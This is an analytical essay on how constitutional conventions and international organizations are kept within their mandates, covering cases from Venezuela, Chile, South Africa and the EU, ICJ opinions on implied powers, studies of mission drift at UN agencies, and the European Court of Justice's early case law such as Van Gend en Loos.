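Partlett, a constitutional lawyer, uses the law of agency to answer Sieyès. If a people handed all its power to representatives, the representatives would be sovereign and the people would not. The people can therefore delegate only the power to propose a text, and must keep the power to accept or refuse it. American judges have long reasoned this way. In 1834 a South Carolina judge pointed out that an all-powerful convention could transfer the state's allegiance to "the grand Turk". In 1874 Pennsylvania's Supreme Court said the argument for an all-powerful convention rested on the fallacy that "the convention and the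 people are identical."

Where voters themselves authorized the convention, a more direct answer is that the same vote created both the body and its limits, so a delegate who appeals to the people's will has to accept both. The highest court of Massachusetts took this view in 1833, and courts in Louisiana, Virginia and Tennessee later did too. This answer is weaker when voters could only accept the convention on the legislature's terms or have no convention. But it would have answered Chávez's claim, because the Venezuelan court had removed the word "original" before the country voted.

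Other scholars would drop constituent power theory. Sethi, in *Looking beyond the constituent power theory*, argues that it fits few modern cases and is easily used to legitimize authoritarian results. Andrew Arato, a political theorist, favours what he calls post-sovereign constitution-making, in which legal rules govern the drafting from start to finish. South Africa is a leading example.

The agency argument has a gap because American courts, though strict with conventions that try to govern, are lenient about a draft that goes beyond the convention's assigned subject once voters have approved it. Tennessee's Supreme Court upheld such an amendment in 1975 because the voters had seen and ratified its exact words. Principals who care about a draft's content therefore need someone to check it before the vote.

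### Convener, delegates and agenda

Elster's firmest advice is to convene a special body, because a legislature that drafts a constitution tends to give itself an important role. The parliaments that wrote Eastern Europe's constitutions after 1989 mostly created weak presidents and kept generous powers of amendment. His later chapter, *Clearing and Strengthening the Channels of Constitution Making*, adds a practical reason by contrasting the Philadelphia delegates, who did nothing but draft, with the French assembly of 1789, which constantly broke off to legislate. South Africa did not follow this advice. Both houses of the parliament elected in 1994 sat together as the Constitutional Assembly and produced a widely admired constitution, but they worked under stricter limits than most special conventions.

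How an assembly is elected can determine whether any later limit on it works. In Venezuela, a majoritarian system turned a clear lead in votes into nearly all the seats, so almost nobody inside the assembly could object. Elster recommends proportional elections for this reason, but they can also seat deputies who try to wreck the process. Václav Havel chose them in Czechoslovakia in 1990 so that his Communist enemies would have seats, and Elster describes some of the Communist deputies as "constitution wreckers".

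Chile elected its Constitutional Convention by a largely proportional system. After mass protests in 2019, the country's parties agreed to let voters decide whether to replace the 1980 constitution, which dated from the Pinochet dictatorship. In 2020, 78 per cent voted to replace it. The convention, elected in May 2021, had 155 members, with near-equal numbers of men and women and 17 seats for Indigenous peoples. The main right-wing list won 37 seats.

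An agenda can limit the subjects a body considers, the form of its answer or the answer's content. The European Convention had only a loose list of subjects. In the Laeken Declaration of December 2001, EU heads of government asked it some sixty questions about the Union's future. It could reply with options or, if it reached consensus, with recommendations. One question was whether simplifying the treaties might lead, in the long run, to a constitutional text. On the opening day in February 2002, the chairman, former French president Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, urged the members to aim for a single proposal and to call it a constitutional treaty. In July 2003 they delivered a complete draft.

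The Convention arguably stayed within the wording of its mandate, since the heads of government had mentioned a constitution. But it gave them a finished text instead of a list of options from which they could have chosen freely. Any government that disliked a clause therefore had to reopen a compromise. The governments reopened some, including the formula for majority voting, but kept most of the draft. If they wanted a free choice, their mandate should have asked only for options.

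South Africa's negotiators limited the content of the final constitution. The white minority government wanted guarantees before an election it was going to lose, and the African National Congress (ANC) insisted that an elected body write the final text. The interim constitution of 1993 met both demands by letting an elected assembly write what it liked as long as it followed 34 principles. These required, for example, an independent judiciary, protection for fundamental rights, and provincial powers not substantially smaller than those in the interim constitution.

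### Voting rules, deadlines and other powers

A supermajority rule protects a minority only if the minority wins enough seats to block a proposal. South Africa required two-thirds of the assembly's 490 members to approve the constitution. The ANC had 312, fifteen short, so it had to bargain. Chile's Convention also required two-thirds, but the right won only 37 seats, well below the 52 needed to block an article, so the majority could write the text without it.

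Voters rejected that text in 2022. For the second attempt Chile lowered the threshold to three-fifths, and in May 2023 the parties of the right won about two-thirds of a new, smaller Constitutional Council. The left had too few seats to block anything. Each body obeyed its voting rule and produced a draft that the other side opposed. *Constitutional Change and Democratization* (2018), a study of how the origins of constitutions affect democracy, finds that civil liberties and checks on government are most likely to improve when several political forces cooperate on the text. A voting rule can bring about that cooperation only when the seats are divided suitably, and the rule is written before anyone knows how they will be divided.

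The European Convention did not vote. Giscard declared when it had reached consensus, which gave him and the small presidium much of the control over the text.

Elster recommends a time limit so that no group can get its way by delay. South Africa allowed two years, and if there was a deadlock, a draft with only majority support could go to a referendum, where it would need 60 per cent. Chile's Convention had nine months, with one three-month extension, and finished on the last day. International IDEA's *Constitutional negotiations* describes the Constituent Assembly that Nepal elected in 2008 as the most inclusive elected body in the country's history, but agreement took eight years and a second assembly, and important groups still rejected the outcome.

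A deadline also needs someone outside the body who can enforce it. Venezuela elected another constituent assembly in 2017, under a constitution that now bars existing authorities from obstructing one. The assembly extended its own two-year term, bypassed the elected, opposition-controlled parliament to pass laws, and closed at the end of 2020 without publishing a draft constitution.

Powers other than drafting are the easiest to forbid and the most dangerous to leave open. For example, when conventions took the American South out of the Union in 1860 and 1861, delegates in six states avoided a popular vote on secession by claiming to be the people themselves, as Partlett recounts. The Texas convention removed the governor, who opposed secession. The Arkansas convention ordered two million dollars in war bonds and put a new constitution into effect without ratification.

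Judges had this record in mind after the Civil War. When a Pennsylvania convention appointed five election commissioners in 1873, the state's Supreme Court struck down the appointments. In 1969, New Mexico's Supreme Court stopped a convention from instructing the legislature to pay out funds. Chile wrote the rule down in advance, barring its Convention from exercising the powers of any other institution, and the Convention complied.

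### Checking the draft and ratifying it

South Africa's Constitutional Assembly adopted its text on 8 May 1996 by 421 votes to 2. The text could not take effect until the Constitutional Court certified that it complied with the 34 principles, and in September the court refused to do so. The judges found, among other faults, that the text made amendment too easy, gave the Bill of Rights no special protection against change, did not sufficiently protect the auditor-general's independence, and left the provinces with substantially less power than they had before. They stressed that it was not their role to decide whether the constitution was wise, and they expected the faults to be easy to fix. The Assembly passed a corrected text in October, and the court certified it in December.

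The Assembly complied with the ruling of eleven judges, although it might have been expected to defy them after passing its text with 421 votes. Compliance was probably easier because the faults were limited and the court had said how to fix them. The Assembly also owed its existence to the interim constitution that required certification, and the parties that negotiated that constitution had put their agreement ahead of any claim to original power.

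Chile's first attempt had weaker checks than its second. A quarter of the Convention's members could together complain to five Supreme Court judges about breaches of procedure, but nobody could challenge the content. For the second attempt, Congress added twelve fixed principles and a committee of fourteen lawyers to apply them. It also appointed 24 experts to prepare a first draft. Elster advises keeping experts to a minimum because, he argues, political compromises last better than technical solutions. But in Chile the experts agreed on their draft across party lines, and problems began when the elected Council rewrote it.

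Voters rejected both texts in referendums, the Convention's in September 2022 by 62 per cent to 38 and the Council's in December 2023 by 56 to 44. The referendums failed as downstream constraints, because neither body wrote a text that most voters would accept. A model in *Ulysses' bonds* (Michel, 2016) may explain this. In the model, referendums can restrain drafters, but they fail in uncertain conditions, which is when they are most needed.

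Chile's first Convention had good reason to be uncertain about what voters would accept. Voting was voluntary when Chileans elected it and compulsory when they judged its work, and about twice as many people took part in the second vote. In 2023 voting was compulsory at both stages, so the same uncertainty does not explain why the Council's majority wrote another partisan draft after seeing the first one fail.

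Every member state had to ratify the European draft. The Convention, unlike the Philadelphia delegates, kept that rule, and in 2005 French voters rejected the text by 55 per cent and Dutch voters by 62. These votes stopped the draft, but rejecting a text does not always stop the ideas in it. The governments moved most of the draft's substance into the Treaty of Lisbon, which took effect in 2009. Only Ireland held a referendum on that treaty.

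### Can an Article V convention keep to one subject?

Under Article V of the US Constitution, Congress must call a convention for proposing amendments when two-thirds of the state legislatures, now 34, apply for one. Any amendment the convention proposes takes effect only if three-quarters of the states, now 38, ratify it.

Kansas became the twentieth state to back the Convention of States Project in early 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Convention of States hits 20. Here’s what happens at 34*. The Kansas Legislature's *Senate Concurrent Resolution No. 1604* (2026) restricts the proposed convention to fiscal restraints on the federal government, limits on federal power, and terms of office for federal officials. A separate campaign for a balanced-budget amendment had 27 states in mid-2025, by the advocates' count in the *Article V Convention Legislative Progress Report*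 (2025).

Some advocates reach a higher figure by adding plenary applications, which name no subject. The older paper *Counting to Two Thirds* adds at least six of these to 27 budget applications to reach 33. *It is time for a state to take Congress to court* (Walker 2026, written with the economist Steve Hanke) counts 39 states by 1979, 30 with fiscal applications and nine with plenary ones. Walker wants a state attorney general to sue Congress for never calling the convention. The State Legislators Article V Caucus' *Congress Has Failed Us* counts the same 39 and holds that the states reached the threshold again in 2016 and 2017.

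There is a separate dispute over whether such a convention can be limited to one subject. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Limited Constitutional Conventions under Article V of the United States Constitution* (1987) concluded that it can, for three reasons. Congress may propose an amendment on a single subject, and Article V gives the states an equal power to start the process. The required two-thirds of the states agree that change is needed only on the subject they all named. State legislatures have also normally named a subject when applying for a convention. The law professors Charles Black, Walter Dellinger and Gerald Gunther held that Article V allows only general conventions, which would choose their own proposals.

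Rappaport's reading of the text is stronger. The phrase "a Convention for proposing Amendments" describes a convention on one subject as well as any other, and Georgia's 1777 constitution already provided for conventions that dealt with alterations specified in advance. He thinks the states could even limit a convention to accepting or refusing one precisely worded amendment.

The argument for a limited convention is hard to reconcile with the higher counts of state applications. If a limited convention is legitimate because 34 states agreed on its subject, then states that asked for a convention on any subject don't clearly count toward the 34. The U.S. Department of Justice also read the Supreme Court as requiring agreement on the same subject at the same time, which makes it harder to rely on a total from 1979. Walker expects the states with fiscal applications to hold a majority at the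 convention and keep it to that subject. They may well do so, but the same majority could also vote to take up other subjects.

A limit that is valid in law still needs someone to enforce it. The U.S. Department of Justice listed four ways:

1. States can refuse to ratify, and thirteen refusals are enough to defeat a proposal.
2. Congress can decline to choose a method of ratification for a proposal that is off the subject, without which the states cannot vote on it.
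3. Courts can review whether the convention kept to its call.
4. Delegates can swear an oath not to go beyond it.

Ratification by three-quarters of the states is the most dependable check, but only if the convention leaves that rule alone. Congress has an interest in blocking any proposal that would restrict it, whether or not the proposal is within the convention's assigned subject. Enforcing oaths or recalling delegates may come too late, since a convention could leave all its binding votes to one final resolution.

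State laws to control delegates may also be invalid. Bloomberg Law's *Federal Court Tosses Kansas Law on US Constitutional Conventions* (2025) reports that a federal judge struck down Kansas's rule requiring a two-thirds vote of each house to apply for a convention, because the power to apply comes from the federal Constitution, not state law. Opponents of a convention make the same argument about delegates' power to propose amendments.

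Rappaport suggests interim safeguards that combine several of these ideas. Legislatures would state in their applications that they will not ratify anything outside the limits, and Congress would bind itself by statute not to send such proposals to the states. He concedes that a risk would remain.

His permanent reform removes the convention's power. Two-thirds of the legislatures would propose an amendment by agreeing on its exact words, and they could hold an advisory convention to work out the wording. A national referendum with a supermajority would replace ratification by the states. A runaway convention would then be harmless, because its text would have no legal standing until the legislatures adopted it. The reform would be difficult to adopt because it is itself an amendment, which must be proposed either by Congress, which would lose its veto, or by the kind of convention that the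 states are afraid to call.

### What the limits prevented and what they cost

Nobody can rerun these cases without the limits, so the middle column of the table is a judgement about what would probably have happened.

| Limit | What it prevented | What it cost |
|---|---|---|
| No powers besides drafting (Chile, 2021–22) | A convention that displaced Congress and the courts | The Convention could not hold referendums on deadlocked articles without an amendment that Congress never passed |
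| Two-thirds vote (South Africa) | A constitution written by the ANC alone | Last-minute compromises on property, schools and employers' lock-outs |
| 34 principles and a court to apply them (South Africa) | Weaker provinces and a Bill of Rights that was easy to change | Seven months' delay, and principles that unelected negotiators had settled |
| A short deadline (Chile, 2021–22) | An assembly that outlived its task | 388 articles drafted in a year, and two months for voters to study them |
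| Compulsory referendum (Chile) | Two constitutions that each suited one side | Four years' work, with the 1980 constitution still in force |
| Ratification by every state (European Union) | A treaty imposed on unwilling members | Two electorates stopped a text that eighteen states had ratified |

The South African combination did the most to limit the drafters, but it is also the hardest to copy, because it needed parties that could agree on principles before the election and a court that all of them would obey. Where there is no such court, the limits to insist on are the ban on drafters using other powers and a ratification rule they cannot change. Venezuela lacked an effective ban, and its referendum did little to restrain the assembly.

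### Early signs that a convention is leaving its remit

The most serious sign of overreach is an attempt by the body to change its own voting rule or the rule for ratification. It matters whether the body asks for new authority or simply declares that it has it. Chile's Convention wanted referendums on deadlocked articles and accepted that only Congress could authorize them. The Venezuelan assembly of 1999 announced its new status and left the courts to react.

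Even a small order to anyone outside the body is nearly as serious. Pennsylvania's five election commissioners mattered less than the Arkansas war bonds, but both conventions had begun to govern. If principals wait for a large case, the body may already have weakened the court that would have heard it.

A claim of sovereignty by some delegates is a weaker sign of overreach than the same claim by the whole assembly. In June 2021, before Chile's Convention met, 34 of its members declared that the parties' agreement did not bind the Convention. The Convention still kept the agreement's two-thirds rule. In Caracas, the whole assembly claimed sovereignty and issued decrees within days.

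When a body's task is to revise a text or answer questions, a complete draft at the start shows that somebody has a larger aim. Madison's Virginia Plan was such a draft, and Giscard's opening speech to the European Convention announced another. The European governments had well over a year to object. Instead, France and Germany sent their foreign ministers to join the Convention, so it is hard to argue that the governments did not want the draft they received.

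## Wording the purpose and powers of a lasting organization

Four parts of a founding document largely determine how far a lasting organization can stretch it. The purpose clause states what the organization is for, and the list of powers states what it may do to achieve that purpose. Prohibitions rule out particular acts, and a residual clause provides for unforeseen needs.

### Purpose, powers, prohibitions and the residual clause

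The WHO's constitution, which governments adopted in 1946, states the organization's purpose as "the attainment by all peoples of the highest possible level of health". Almost anything people do affects their health, so this excludes very little. The next article lists 22 functions, such as coordinating international health work and proposing treaties. The last is to take "all necessary action to attain the objective of the Organization", which removes much of the limit set by the other 21.

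A wide purpose does little harm when an organization can only study and advise, but it matters much more when it can give orders or spend large sums. This is one reason to pair strong powers with a narrow purpose, as the ECB's founders did.

Prohibitions last longer when they name an act than when they name a category. The World Bank's founding articles forbid its officers to interfere in the political affairs of members and allow them to consider only economic matters. For decades the staff treated corruption as politics and mostly left it alone. In the 1990s the Bank's leaders decided that corruption was an economic problem, and it became a large part of the Bank's work although nobody had changed the text. An institution can still get around a ban on a named act. The EU treaties forbid the ECB to buy bonds directly from governments, and during the euro crisis it bought them from investors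 instead.

The best-known residual clause is Article 352 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It applies when the EU needs to act to reach one of its objectives but the treaties have not provided the power. The Commission must propose the measure, the European Parliament must consent, and the member governments must agree unanimously. The 1957 version covered only objectives connected with the common market, but governments read it broadly. In 1979 they used it to adopt a law protecting wild birds, eight years before the treaty gave them any express powers over the environment.

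Later drafters and courts limited the clause. The Commission must now draw national parliaments' attention to any proposal under it. Governments may not use it for foreign policy, or to harmonize national laws where the treaties rule that out. In 1996 the European Court of Justice held that the clause could not take the EU into the European Convention on Human Rights, because a step of that size required a treaty amendment. In 2009 Germany's constitutional court required the German parliament to approve each use by law before the government votes for it.

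Article 352 and the last item on the WHO's list both deal with the unforeseen. The WHO's clause has no procedure of its own, so whoever is acting can rely on it, whereas Article 352 requires every government to agree that the gap exists and that this measure should fill it. The drawback of Article 352 is that one government can block a useful measure.

### How the International Court of Justice reads a charter

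An organization without a residual clause can still argue that its charter implies the power it needs. In September 1948 gunmen in Jerusalem killed Folke Bernadotte, the UN's mediator in Palestine, and the General Assembly asked whether the UN could claim compensation when its agents were harmed. The International Court of Justice answered yes in *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949), finding that the UN Charter implied this power, and its reasoning has guided how charters are read ever since.

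The judges reasoned that members had given the UN organs and special duties and promised to assist it, which made sense only if it was a legal person separate from them. It could not do its work if "fifty-eight or more Foreign Offices" had to act together each time, so it could bring claims for damage to itself. Claims for the victim's own losses were harder to justify, since a state normally makes them for its citizens. The judges answered that the UN sends agents into danger, that they need protection to do their jobs, and that relying on their own governments for it might cost them their independence. They concluded that an organization has the powers its charter confers "by necessary implication as being essential to the performance of its duties".

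The court also allowed claims against states that had never joined the UN. The editorial comment *Jural Personality of the United Nations* observed that this went beyond the Charter's articles on legal capacity.

Four judges dissented on the victim's losses. *Dissenting Opinion by Judge Badawi Pacha* relied on the older rule that an individual's loss differs in kind from a state's. The objection that matters most to a drafter came from the American judge, Green Hackworth, who thought that an implied power had to follow from a power the charter expressly granted. The majority had instead derived this one from the UN's purposes and functions. A short list of powers therefore implies few others on Hackworth's approach, but on the majority's approach a wide purpose can still imply many.

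The *Certain Expenses* opinion of 1962 gave organizations still more latitude. The UN had sent troops to Egypt after the Suez crisis and then to the Congo, on peacekeeping missions that the Charter does not mention. France and the Soviet Union refused to pay their share. By nine votes to five, the court held that these were ordinary expenses of the UN. When the UN takes an action that can fairly be called appropriate to one of its stated purposes, the court presumes that the action is within the UN's powers. One of those purposes is to maintain international peace and security, so the presumption is broad. The two governments still did not pay, and the dispute kept the General Assembly from voting normally for most of its 1964 session.

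The International Court of Justice's *Legality of the Use by a State of Nuclear Weapons* (1996) shows a limit of the presumption of validity. The WHO had asked the court about nuclear weapons, and its supporters relied on that presumption. The judges refused to answer, by 11 votes to 3. They repeated from 1962 that "each organ must, in the first place at least, determine its own jurisdiction", but said they had to check the WHO's conclusion about its jurisdiction before giving an opinion, and they disagreed with that conclusion.

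The judges accepted that the WHO could study the effects of nuclear weapons on health and take measures to protect people from them. But doctors would have to do the same things for the casualties whether or not an attack was lawful, so a power to ask about its lawfulness was not essential to any of the WHO's 22 functions, even the last. The WHO's assembly had reasoned that only prevention could deal with the effects of nuclear war, and that prevention required clarity about the law. The judges replied that the WHO could undertake only the kinds of prevention that fell within its functions.

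The court also read the WHO's constitution alongside the UN Charter, which leaves the use of force and disarmament to the UN itself. It wrote that the idea of a specialized agency would mean very little if an agency could take up the legality of a weapon just by showing that the weapon affected its objectives. The court did answer a similar question from the General Assembly the same day.

The judges also considered the organization's past practice, as they do when interpreting any charter, so a habit that no member challenges can become evidence of a power. They found that the WHO had no practice of addressing the lawfulness of weapons, and they would not treat the resolution itself, which some members had opposed, as a practice. A government that dislikes a new activity should therefore object on the record the first time it happens.

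In the 1996 opinion, the court quoted its predecessor's ruling on a commission that managed the Danube, under which such a body can use its functions "to their full extent" unless its statute restricts it. If a charter doesn't mention a power, the organization is therefore presumed to have it within its field but not outside it. A drafter who wants a limit within the field has to write a prohibition, because a court may go beyond the listed powers and add any it considers essential.

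### What produces drift

Few of these disputes reach a court, so the legal tests can't show what usually makes organizations drift. A study of sixteen UN institutions by Heldt and colleagues gives some evidence on wording. They worked from 23 reports by the UN's inspection unit and scored each institution on how precise its mandate is, who controls hiring, how widely it delegates internally, and how much access it gives outsiders. The study has seventeen cases because it counts the World Tourism Organization twice, before and after a reorganization. It found two combinations of these features associated with agency slack.

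Eleven of the seventeen cases showed slack, and the two combinations account for nine of them. By a direct count of the scores, five of the eight cases with vague mandates showed slack, as did six of the nine with precise ones. Staffing rules made a much larger difference. Slack appeared in ten of the eleven cases where those rules favoured the organization and in one of the six where they favoured the members. But seventeen cases are too few to prove a cause.

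The Universal Postal Union has a precise mandate but scored highest for slack. The International Civil Aviation Organization has a fairly vague mandate but showed no slack, because its members take part in its daily management. The World Tourism Organization's mandate was equally vague in both periods, but the signs of slack faded after its staffing rules changed in the members' favour. The Food and Agriculture Organization is the exception on hiring, because it has control over its staff but showed little slack. Heldt and colleagues point to its precise mandate and its many short contracts, which leave staff little time to develop a common outlook.

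*The Scope Expansion of International Organizations* (Liu, 2026) measures the spread of activities more directly, using 630,500 job advertisements from 234 organizations between 2007 and 2024. Liu trained a language model to sort the advertisements by subject. The share of UNESCO's jobs concerned with education fell, for example, although its formal responsibility for education never changed.

The founders may have wanted some of this spread. Liu finds that about 60 per cent of the work the International Atomic Energy Agency advertises concerns energy, and the rest covers subjects such as health and agriculture. But the agency's statute commits it to promoting atomic energy's contribution to health and prosperity, so breeding better seeds with nuclear techniques seems well within its purpose.

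To find out why organizations take up new subjects, Liu compared them before and after sudden changes in the world, such as the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Liu treated the member with the largest economy as each organization's lead state and judged that state's interest in AI mainly from its speeches to the UN General Assembly. The comparison group consisted of bodies with no obvious connection to the subject, such as an African agency for animal health.

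In organizations whose lead state had become more interested in AI, the share of work on AI and telecommunications rose by about 24 percentage points relative to that group. Other organizations showed no significant change. The 2015 Paris climate negotiations produced a similar pattern, with the share of climate work rising by about 27 points.

Interest in climate could also fall. In the year after Donald Trump's election in November 2016, the climate share of new jobs at US-led development organizations fell by about 26 percentage points relative to development organizations led by other states. Across all US-led organizations, the fall was about 9 points and was not statistically significant.

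The estimates for AI need some caution. Liu combined AI with telecommunications because few jobs dealt with AI alone. Liu also classed the United States, China and Indonesia as uninterested in global AI governance, although their speeches mentioned AI, because they did not favour general multilateral cooperation. This reading of their policies is reasonable, but it is a judgement that affects which organizations count as having an interested lead state.

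An organization can even move into a field where it has no expertise. UNESCO did so in bioethics, the study of moral questions in medicine and biology, which was closer to the work of other organizations. Its officials recruited outside specialists, and in 1993 it set up an International Bioethics Committee. The specialists enabled UNESCO to do the work and gave it some authority in the field, and relying on them kept a potentially divisive subject from becoming a political quarrel. UNESCO's members later adopted declarations on the human genome in 1997 and on bioethics and human rights in 2005. Principals therefore cannot rely on a lack of expertise to keep an organization within its field, although this kind of expansion requires that governments are not already deadlocked over the subject.

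### Officials who design new organizations

Staff of existing organizations can influence a new one before it has a charter. Johnson and Urpelainen's *International Bureaucrats and the Formation of Intergovernmental Organizations* (2012) found that such officials had taken part in creating about 65 per cent of a random sample of 180 organizations. According to Johnson's *The Making of Global Governance*, officials have helped to create more than half of the new organizations in every decade since the 1950s.

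Officials who took part often had little influence. In about 80 of the 180 cases, they only supported negotiations among governments, or the records gave too little detail to show that they did more. They had real influence over the design in about 35. Officials took part more often when an organization needed more specialist knowledge. Governments acting alone created 64 per cent of the organizations that needed little expertise, most of them forums for discussion, but only 23 per cent of those that needed the most.

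Johnson and Urpelainen argue that governments may give more freedom to officials who disagree with them when those officials prefer things as they are and stand to lose from the new body. Governments need the officials' knowledge and cannot force them to use it well, so they have to offer them influence over the body's design in return.

UNAIDS, the UN's joint programme on AIDS, is their main case. By 1993 six agencies, including the WHO and the World Bank, were running separate AIDS programmes, and donors such as Sweden, the Netherlands and the United States wanted a single body. The agencies objected, and donors threatened to cut their funding. The threat was not credible because nobody else had the agencies' knowledge and local contacts. The donors then let the six agencies design the new body themselves. Each agency got a permanent seat on its board, while governments rotate through 22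 seats.

Officials have less bargaining power when they want a new body more than governments do. When the UN's environment programme pressed for an ambitious regional body for the Caribbean in the early 1980s, the Reagan administration cut its contribution. The officials wanted the body enough to keep working on the plan, but governments vetted their proposals, and the final convention had no specific targets.

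Officials can also write protection from governments into an organization's design. Johnson gives the example of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Two existing UN bodies, the environment programme and the World Meteorological Organization, partly fund it, so the United States can't put as much pressure on it by withholding money. In 2002 the Bush administration campaigned against a second term for the panel's American chair and helped elect an Indian economist, who promptly criticized US environmental policy.

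The statistical evidence is weaker than the evidence from individual cases. Johnson and Urpelainen identified technical organizations by searching descriptions for words such as "data" and "satellite", and they found a modest correlation of 0.27 between expertise and officials' influence. Still, governments that ask officials to draft a charter should expect clauses that favor those officials, and should read the clauses on funding and board seats first.

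### Do staff or powerful members drive expansion?

Both sides can cite the IMF as evidence. Babb and Buira blamed the US Treasury for much of the growth in loan conditions. But in 2023 a US Treasury official told the Fund that it "should not be experts on climate issues", although the Biden administration supported international cooperation on climate. A senior IMF official told Liu that the organization's leaders "always need to be relevant". When demand for IMF loans fell in the 2000s, they looked for other work that would matter to the Fund's main shareholders.

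If governments directed the expansion, one would expect them to pay for work on a subject before the organization took it up. For 90 organizations, Liu matched the job advertisements with records of contributions that donors had reserved for particular purposes, and found no sign that funding for climate work came before the work itself. This suggests that staff take up a subject before governments fund it.

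But they seem to move toward what a powerful member already wants. At the Caribbean Development Bank, according to one of Liu's interviews, the staff and many members wanted more private-sector projects. The idea struggled because Canada was not interested, while the bank did more and more work on gender equality, which was a Canadian priority.

A sceptic could reply that when a region's largest economy becomes interested in AI, its neighbours usually do too, so an organization may be following its whole membership. Liu partly answers this with a test that controls for the share of interested members. The response was stronger where power was more concentrated within the leading group, which makes the lead state's influence more plausible but doesn't prove it.

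The most convincing account combines the two explanations. Officials choose when and how to expand their organization's role, and the interests of its strongest member largely determine which expansions last. Officials can also go further than that member will accept, as US complaints about the IMF's climate work show.

Negotiations among the founders are another cause. In *Unintended Agency Problems*, Bradford, Gadinis and Linos (2018) argue that each government insists on including its own priorities, and the resulting broad mandate lets the staff choose among them. They argue that the same bargaining produces the consensus rules that later protect the staff, since no government wants the others to outvote it.

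A narrow list of functions gives members grounds to refuse what the staff propose. It helps much less when a powerful member supports the proposal, because the staff will find a reading of the list that permits it. Weaker members need a vote on new subjects before the work starts.

### One purpose clause in three versions

Heldt and colleagues give UNESCO's purpose clause as an example of a vague one. Under it, UNESCO's purpose is to contribute to peace and security by promoting collaboration "through education, science and culture" to increase respect for justice, the rule of law and human rights. The table shows the clause rewritten in three degrees of tightness, with each version tested on three things that UNESCO did.

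| Version | Wording | Bioethics declarations, 1997 and 2005 | Pacific tsunami warning system, from 1965 | Recommendation on the ethics of AI, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | The organization shall promote cooperation in education, science and culture in order to further human rights. | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Middle | The organization shall help its members to run schools, carry out research and preserve their heritage. It may collect data, train teachers and researchers, coordinate joint research and propose agreements on these subjects. It may work on another subject only if two-thirds of its members approve in advance, for six years at a time, after hearing any agency already responsible for it. | Vote needed | Research allowed; vote needed for a permanent warning service | Vote needed |
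| Tight | The organization shall publish statistics on schooling, keep a register of cultural sites that members nominate, and arrange exchanges of researchers. It shall perform no other functions. | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

The loose version would rule out almost nothing. Bioethics involves both science and human rights, so a court that applied the 1962 presumption would very probably uphold the declarations. The 1996 opinion might still keep UNESCO from asking whether a particular weapon was lawful, but few proposals are that far outside its field.

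Under the tight version, members would always know what they had agreed to. A court would probably still imply the powers to hire staff and sign contracts, since the listed functions require them. But UNESCO could not have helped warn Pacific countries of tsunamis without a new mandate. Under its present constitution, a fundamental change of aims requires a two-thirds vote of the member states' conference and then acceptance by two-thirds of the governments. That could take years, during which members might also argue about other amendments.

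The middle version would probably not have kept UNESCO out of bioethics. Its members adopted the 2005 declaration by acclamation, so two-thirds of them might well have approved the subject in the early 1990s. But they would have had to decide before the new committee had experts and drafts, and the WHO could have argued that the subject belonged to it. The six-year limit would also have forced supporters to find a new majority, and no powerful state could have pushed the subject through or kept it going alone.

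Requiring a renewal vote every six years makes a warning service harder to staff and to trust, so drafters might exempt services that protect lives. They would also need to decide who appoints the staff, since none of the three versions covers hiring.

A determined official could still get around the middle version by arguing that the ethics of research is part of research, so the organization may propose an agreement on it without a vote. Members would disagree about this, and the clause does not name anyone to settle the dispute.

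## Choosing who rules on the limits: the European Court of Justice

Someone has to settle disputes about what a purpose clause means. The six governments that signed the Treaty of Rome in 1957 gave that job to the European Court of Justice (ECJ) in Luxembourg. The treaty founded the European Economic Community, a common market that later became the core of the EU. Within thirty years the ECJ had given national judges three instructions that do not appear in the treaty's text: to enforce the treaty for private citizens, to disregard national statutes that conflicted with it, and to let only the ECJ strike down Community acts.

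### What the treaty provided

The table uses the 1957 article numbers, though the articles have since been renumbered several times. The Council in the table is the body in which ministers of the member governments vote on Community laws.

| Article | What it provided | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Members "shall refrain from introducing between themselves any new customs duties" | Whether an importer could rely on the ban in court |
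| 164 | The ECJ ensures that "the law is observed" in the interpretation and application of the treaty | How the treaty ranks against national law |
| 169, 170 | The Commission or another member may take a member to the ECJ for breaking the treaty | Whether anyone else may act against a breach |
| 173 | The ECJ may annul acts of the Council and the Commission for "lack of competence" | Who may object when the ECJ itself goes too far |
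| 177 | A national court "may" ask the ECJ what the treaty means, and a court of last resort "shall" ask | What the national judge does if the answer conflicts with a statute |
| 189 | A regulation, one kind of Community law, is "directly applicable in all Member States" | Whether it outranks a later statute, and whether the treaty itself applies directly |
| 219 | Members may settle disputes about the treaty only by the methods it provides | Whether this restrains their own courts |

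Article 177 turned out to matter most. It created the preliminary reference, which works like this:

1. Someone goes to a national court and relies on a Community rule.
2. The judge suspends the case and sends the ECJ a question about the rule.
3. The parties, the Commission and any member government may submit written observations.
4. The ECJ interprets the rule. It may not apply the rule to the case or declare a national law invalid.
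5. The national judge resumes the case and decides it in line with the answer.

When the Commission sued a government under Article 169, judges in another country ruled on the case, and until 1993 the ECJ could not fine a state that ignored the ruling. A preliminary reference instead ends with a judgment from the country's own court, which a government cannot ignore without defying its own legal system. The political scientist Karen Alter argues that the founders never meant preliminary references to let people challenge national laws.

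### Van Gend en Loos: rights for individuals

In September 1960 the transport company Van Gend en Loos brought a chemical used in glue from West Germany into the Netherlands. Dutch customs charged a duty of 8 per cent. The company argued that Article 12 forbade this because the rate had been 3 per cent when the treaty took effect in 1958. The Dutch customs court asked the ECJ whether a company could rely on Article 12.

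The Netherlands, Belgium and West Germany, half of the six members, answered that it could not. Their arguments appear in the European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court, Van Gend & Loos, Case 26-62* (1963). The Dutch government pointed out that Article 12 addresses states and that Articles 169 and 170 already provided a procedure for breaches. It warned that a second route might make states less willing to cooperate in future. Belgium argued that only Dutch courts could decide the rank of a treaty in Dutch law. The German government argued that a German customs duty that broke Article 12 would still be valid in German law. The ECJ's adviser, Advocate-General Karl Roemer, also thought that the article imposed a duty only on states.

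The judges ruled for the company on this point. They reasoned that the treaty aimed to create a common market, which directly concerns private traders, and was therefore "more than an agreement which merely creates mutual obligations". They also cited the preamble, which refers to peoples as well as governments, and Article 177, which was meant to keep interpretation uniform and so implied that citizens could invoke Community law before national judges. They concluded that the Community was "a new legal order of international law" whose subjects included individuals. Article 12 was a clear and unconditional ban that needed no further legislation, so it gave importers rights that national courts had to protect, a principle lawyers call direct effect.

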